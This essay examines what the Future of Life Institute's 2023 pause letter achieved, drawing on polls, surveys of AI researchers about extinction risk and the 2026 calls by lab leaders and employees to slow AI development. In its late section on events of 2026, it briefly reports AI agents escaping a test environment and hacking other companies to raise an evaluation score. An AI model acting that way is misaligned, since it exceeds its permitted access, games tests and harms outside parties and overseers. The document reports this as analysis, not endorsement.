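FLI's best documentary evidence is an open letter published on 17 April by twelve legislators working on the European Union's AI Act (European Parliament, 2023). The legislators "took note" of FLI's letter and shared some of its concerns, but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a global summit.

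The legislators also said they agreed with the letter's "core message", which they took to be the need for "significant political attention". That is a generous reading of a demand to stop training, but it is close to the goal Tegmark later described. Their own letter shows that the people drafting Europe's AI law had read FLI's letter and thought it worth citing. They might have done as much without it, though, since they said they were prompted by recent advances in AI and the public's new access to it.

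Tegmark's reply is also evidence of his intentions. According to Reuters' *EU lawmakers urges summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), he said that "a key goal" of the letter had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation", and that many people had held back "for fear of being seen as paranoid Luddites". He gave this account within four weeks of the letter, five months before the Semafor interview, so he did not invent it in September to excuse a failed pause. However, the letter was already famous by April, and he did not rank this goal above the pause.

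The United States Senate held a hearing on AI on 16 May, and Tegmark has cited such hearings as a result of the letter. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes a memorandum from FLI, and one of the three witnesses, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had signed the letter. But in their opening statements the senators credited the technology. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier because AI "had not burst into public consciousness". Richard Blumenthal, its chair, played a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading remarks by ChatGPT, and said his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs.

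The senators discussed a pause at the hearing. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* quotes Cory Booker saying, "There will be no pause," because no body existed to enforce one. An idea is within the Overton window once a senator can discuss it without embarrassment, even if he thinks it hopeless. By that standard, the letter had brought at least the word "pause" into the window within two months.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the question of existential risk reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament that year. Much of this attention followed the Statement on AI Risk, the one-sentence warning about extinction that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

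### How much of this the letter caused

ChatGPT came before the letter and probably mattered most. It explains the surge in coverage, and it gave ordinary people a reason to form an opinion, as Tegmark said on Lever Time. YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of people who never used them. Some of that gap must be due to age, since younger adults were much more worried than older ones, but the gap fits the idea that using the technology made the danger easier to believe.

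OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter, so no monthly or quarterly survey could separate their effects on public concern. The two were also linked, since FLI called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and used GPT-4 as its example of what was going wrong. A letter with the same signatories a year earlier would surely have received less attention.

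Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His departure came just before the Reuters/Ipsos poll and the surge in stories about regulation. The Statement on AI Risk followed. Unlike the letter, it used the word "extinction" and had the support of the leading labs' heads. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed with the statement. The Center for AI Safety explained that experts still found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks. If so, the letter had not fully achieved what Tegmark credits it with.

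The letter may have made the later warnings easier to give, and if so, FLI deserves some of the credit for them. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi showed that coverage of this kind can move opinion a little. But nobody has measured how many people read about the letter, or how long any effect on them lasted.

The letter's most distinctive contribution was the idea of a pause. YouGov polled Americans about a pause because FLI had asked for one, and the European legislators cited the letter by name. ChatGPT and Hinton's resignation could have made people worry without giving them a specific demand to argue about. Getting people to debate a pause is a narrower achievement than making AI risk mainstream, but there is much better evidence that the letter did it.

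Signatories tended to judge the letter's effect generously. Stuart Russell had long joked that if aliens emailed humanity to announce their arrival, humanity would send an out-of-office reply. In the Future of Life Institute's six-month statement, he said that after the letter humanity and its governments "returned to the office" and read the email. But Marcus complained in the same statement of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". His judgement deserves extra weight because, as a signatory, he had good reason to call the letter a success.

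Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, told Axios that September that the letter was "virtue signalling" with no real effect. That was a fair judgement of the labs, which kept training models, but he overlooked the European legislators who had already cited the letter when they promised new rules.

### Whether the change lasted

By May 2024, Tegmark thought the gains were slipping away. At an international AI summit in Seoul, he told the Guardian that industry lobbying had shifted the discussion from extinction, the risk that worried him most, to a much broader idea of safety. He feared this would delay strict regulation for too long, and compared the delay to the decades between the discovery that smoking causes cancer and serious controls on tobacco.

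They soon became less comfortable discussing safety as well. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

FLI responded that October with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, who had not signed the 2023 letter, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Tegmark told the Associated Press that the argument used to be mostly "the nerds versus the nerds", but that criticism had now become very mainstream. That is hard to reconcile with his claim two years earlier that the 2023 letter had "exploded into the public sphere", although he may have meant that the coalition was now broader,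 which it was.

Public concern about AI changed less than the politics did. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same as in August 2023. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of adults thought so, including majorities in both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It also cited a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

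These results suggest that the worry of 2023 was more than a passing panic. They are much weaker evidence of the letter's influence, because Americans had by then seen more than three years of rapid progress in AI and had many newer reasons to worry.

Some critics still think the warnings have failed. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, wrote that three years after the letter "humans are still around", and that most people who predicted extinction had retreated to predicting mass unemployment. The first point is weak, since FLI never gave a date for human extinction. The group was also writing because Anthropic had just called for the option of a pause, so the idea had survived. Its better argument was that rival governments would not trust one another to stop and, even if they could detect cheating, could not force a powerful state to comply.

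### Concern without binding rules

People spoke up after the letter, and politicians listened to some extent, but governments have mostly not imposed the safety standards that Tegmark expected would lead to a pause.

On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre listed three advances by governments. President Biden had ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. He still described the most powerful systems as "largely ungoverned". The declaration committed its signatories only to cooperate, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The AI Act is binding, but the European Commission had proposed it almost two years before the letter. At best, FLI can claim to have added urgency to the Act's rules for foundation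 models.

By the summer of 2026, American policy had moved only slightly back toward oversight. That June, according to the Internet Governance Project, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier proposal would have allowed 90 days, and officials had considered rules like those for approving medicines, the approach Tegmark wanted.

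The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported in 2023 that 56% of voters favoured a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% opposed one, in the first poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution. Lack of public support therefore does not explain the gap. A likelier explanation is that hardly anyone voted on the issue. A politician loses little by ignoring a view that most voters hold but few consider important, especially when companies are lobbying hard on the other side.

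*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes a related argument that talking to the public directly about existential risk will not build the movement needed to win regulation. If that is right, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could keep achieving what Tegmark calls the letter's key goal without getting any closer to a pause. In September 2026, when world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, FLI welcomed the call but said that the situation "requires practical solutions".

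## Whether researchers and executives privately agreed

Tegmark also claims that people in AI already shared the worry in March 2023 but kept quiet about it. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold a view but stay silent because each thinks few others share it.

Suppose 60 of 100 researchers would like AI development to slow down. Each of them guesses that only 10 colleagues agree, and would speak up only if they thought at least 30 did. All 60 stay silent, so none of them has a reason to revise the guess. If someone publishes the names of 30 who want to slow down, the other 30 can speak too, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. An organiser can get the first 30 by collecting names privately and publishing them together. FLI did roughly this, gathering hundreds of signatures from researchers and people in industry before it released the letter.

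This can explain what happened in 2023 only if the worry was common, people underestimated how common it was, and that mistake kept them quiet. There is fairly good evidence that the worry was common, but very little about the other two conditions.

A researcher or executive who privately agreed might have thought that AI carries a grave risk, that development should slow down, or that labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Many people who think the risk is grave still oppose the pause.

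Tegmark's accounts of private conversations give some evidence that researchers and executives wanted to slow down, but none that they supported the six-month pause. He told Lex Fridman that commercial pressure was making the labs go faster than they were comfortable with. He told Albergotti that company leaders and research colleagues who used to expect human-level AI in decades now privately expected it in a year or two. That timeline makes the risk more urgent for anyone who believes in it, but a person can expect powerful AI soon and still be eager to build it. Tegmark named none of these people, so outsiders cannot check what they told him.

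### Why people signed

The best evidence about the signatories comes from *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper by two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec. In April and May 2023, they emailed 143 early signatories. These were the first hundred with public addresses, plus nearly everyone on the early list with a link to MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The interviewees included a robot ethicist, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and several company founders, and all approved how the paper represented them.

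Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any of them had expected one. In June 2023, Elon Musk told a conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). Tegmark's statement that he never expected an immediate pause is easier to believe because other signatories had said the same about themselves months earlier.

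Many of the interviewees didn't agree with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. A large majority did not share the fear of an apocalypse. Vardi said people had to deal with the "clear and present danger", and others talked about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was an exception. He thought even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4.

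These signatories did all agree that development was moving too fast, and they had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which is close to the mechanism Tegmark had in mind. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, said he would be happy with the public attention even if the moratorium failed.

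The interviews are evidence of a shared wish to slow down, but much weaker evidence of a shared fear of extinction. They are also weak evidence that people had been pressured into silence. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, had worried for years about how journals and the press presented AI, but Struckman and Kupiec do not list escaping ridicule among the main motives for signing. They did not set out to test for it, and people who had just signed a famous letter may have been less afraid of ridicule than colleagues who refused.

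### What the signatures can show

A signature count cannot show how common a view was, because people who disagreed had no way to be counted. FLI also let people add names without checks at first, and Yann LeCun was listed even though he had not signed. FLI later began vetting names. Struckman and Kupiec put the total above 50,000 when FLI's own count was a little over half that, perhaps because their figure included names FLI had not yet checked.

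Self-selection can badly distort estimates of opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk. Before the event began, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers answering almost the same question in a large survey gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience was not made up of AI researchers and answered more than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a good part of it.

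### What researchers said anonymously

That large survey is the best test of Tegmark's claim, because respondents could answer without colleagues finding out. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract mainly worried people, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, and found no sign of response bias large enough to matter much. (They thank Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, among many others, for help with the research.)

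Two of their questions about extinction had also appeared in a 2022 survey, before ChatGPT and the letter.

| Probability that respondents gave | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |

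Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023 put the chance at 10% or more. These numbers would be alarming in any other industry, and researchers were already giving them before FLI published its letter. The 2022 samples were too small to rule out a shift of about four percentage points in the mean, but there is no sign of a large one. On a broader question about the long-run effects of AI, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

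This fits Tegmark's account quite well. If the letter changed what researchers were willing to say but not what they believed, their anonymous answers should have stayed about the same. They would also have stayed the same if the letter had no effect on researchers. The 2022 results were already public, so the worry was hardly secret, though a researcher who had not seen them could still have felt alone in worrying.

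Researchers were much more divided about slowing down. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred pace | Somewhat | Much | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than now | 22.8% | 15.6% | 38.4% |
| Slower than now | 29.9% | 4.8% | 34.7% |
| No change | – | – | 26.9% |

About 35% of the published researchers surveyed wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster. Respondents had to assume that any change would affect "all projects equally", so nobody had to worry about falling behind a rival. Their answers therefore show who resembles the reluctant labs in the earlier payoff table and who resembles the eager ones, which the labs' behaviour could not show. The reluctant were a large minority. The survey had no question about a six-month stop, but fewer than one in twenty respondents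 chose "much slower". Most respondents do not run the leading labs, and the people who do could be more or less reluctant.

Whether researchers misjudged one another is harder to say. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A worried researcher in a field where most people think that has some reason to keep quiet, even if many of those colleagues would privately give extinction a 5% chance. But the respondents may have been thinking of the general public, and the question was not about how many of their colleagues were worried. To detect pluralistic ignorance, researchers would need to have respondents guess that number, then compare the guesses with the true figure.

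Another reason researchers were quiet may be that many had not thought about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and the least familiar were also the least concerned. Grace and colleagues likewise found that people who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. This could be because reading about safety makes people worry, or because worried people read more about it. If reading causes the worry, an open letter could spread concern by giving people a new argument, rather than revealing concern they already had.

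### What insiders said in 2026

In 2023 the leading executives said little in public to suggest that they wanted a pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one when asked about the letter on a podcast (Mollman, 2023). By May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the Statement on AI Risk, which made their belief in a grave risk public but did not call for a slowdown.

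At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied, "I would prefer that," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Asked in another session whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis said, "I think so." Both insisted that they couldn't slow down alone, and Amodei said that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

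In July, Pacing the Frontier showed that such views went well beyond two chief executives. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it at first, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that AI research might soon become automated and accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work.

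The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post supporting the request, thought the wording had attracted signatories. He argued that people could sign if they only wanted the option of slowing down later, and that "pacing" was easier to accept than "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". He thought many people would not have signed if the request had used the word "stop". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, disliked how vague the wording was, complaining that a phrase like "address emerging risks" could refer to today's security problems or to machines replacing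 humanity.

The signatories' own statements varied accordingly. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and called the 2026 letter the first of its kind that seemed reasonable. That last comment is evidence against the idea that everyone who signed in 2026 had secretly agreed with FLI in 2023.

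According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those who did not sign may have agreed, disagreed or never seen the text. Signing also does not clearly reveal a view that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been afraid to voice, because both companies endorsed the request, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

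Tegmark found the comments more dramatic. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview broadcast that week, he said he had read almost all of them and that many of the workers were "really terrified". He said many thought humanity was about two years from losing control. Outsiders can check this, unlike his private conversations of 2023, because the comments are on the letter's website. The statements from Gao and others show that some signatories were very frightened. But only some signatories left comments, and the most frightened probably had the most to say. Tegmark accurately described the letter's request as building brakes in case people need them. He did not mention the 2023 letter or claim that it had made this one possible.

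On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the companies must slow down. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon agreed. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

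The agreement was partial and not very specific. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could be, which is much less than a six-month halt to every large training run.

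### Old views or changed minds

The strongest evidence that executives had wanted to slow down for some time is what Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos. They spoke before the most alarming events of the year, so those events cannot explain their preference. They also described the same trap that Tegmark described in 2023, and OpenAI had raised the idea of limiting compute before the Pause letter. On this reading, the executives had long held this view and became more willing to stress it.

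The case that people changed their minds rests on events between January and September and what those involved said about them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists the main events. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. In June, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and called for a way to coordinate a global pause. In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on an evaluation. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training for a while.

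In January, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei complained that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 was often exaggerated, but warned that the world was now "considerably closer to real danger". In September he wrote that he had become convinced of the need for pacing "over the last few months". When Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July letter, he wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. Both men say their views had changed. An executive who trained large models throughout 2023 has a motive to date his doubts to 2026, but an employee like Penington has much less of one.

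The two readings are compatible if many insiders always thought they should slow down only once the danger was close and everyone else would do the same. Such a person could have disagreed with the Pause letter in 2023 and signed Pacing the Frontier in 2026 without hiding anything or changing principles. I think this is the most likely account of Amodei and Altman, and it supports less than Tegmark claims. They would have shared his worry about where AI was heading, but not his judgement that GPT-4 was the place to stop.

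Pluralistic ignorance explains the executives' behaviour particularly badly. Hassabis and Amodei told each other on a public stage that they would prefer to slow down, but their companies kept competing. The two men knew they agreed but had no way to hold each other to slowing down.

It may fit the employees better. Mowshowitz took the July letter as evidence that support was stronger than people like him had thought, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad to see a "consensus across labs". If well-informed observers were surprised in 2026 by how many lab employees would sign, perhaps the employees had underestimated one another too. But in that case, the Pause letter had still not led many of them to speak openly more than three years later.
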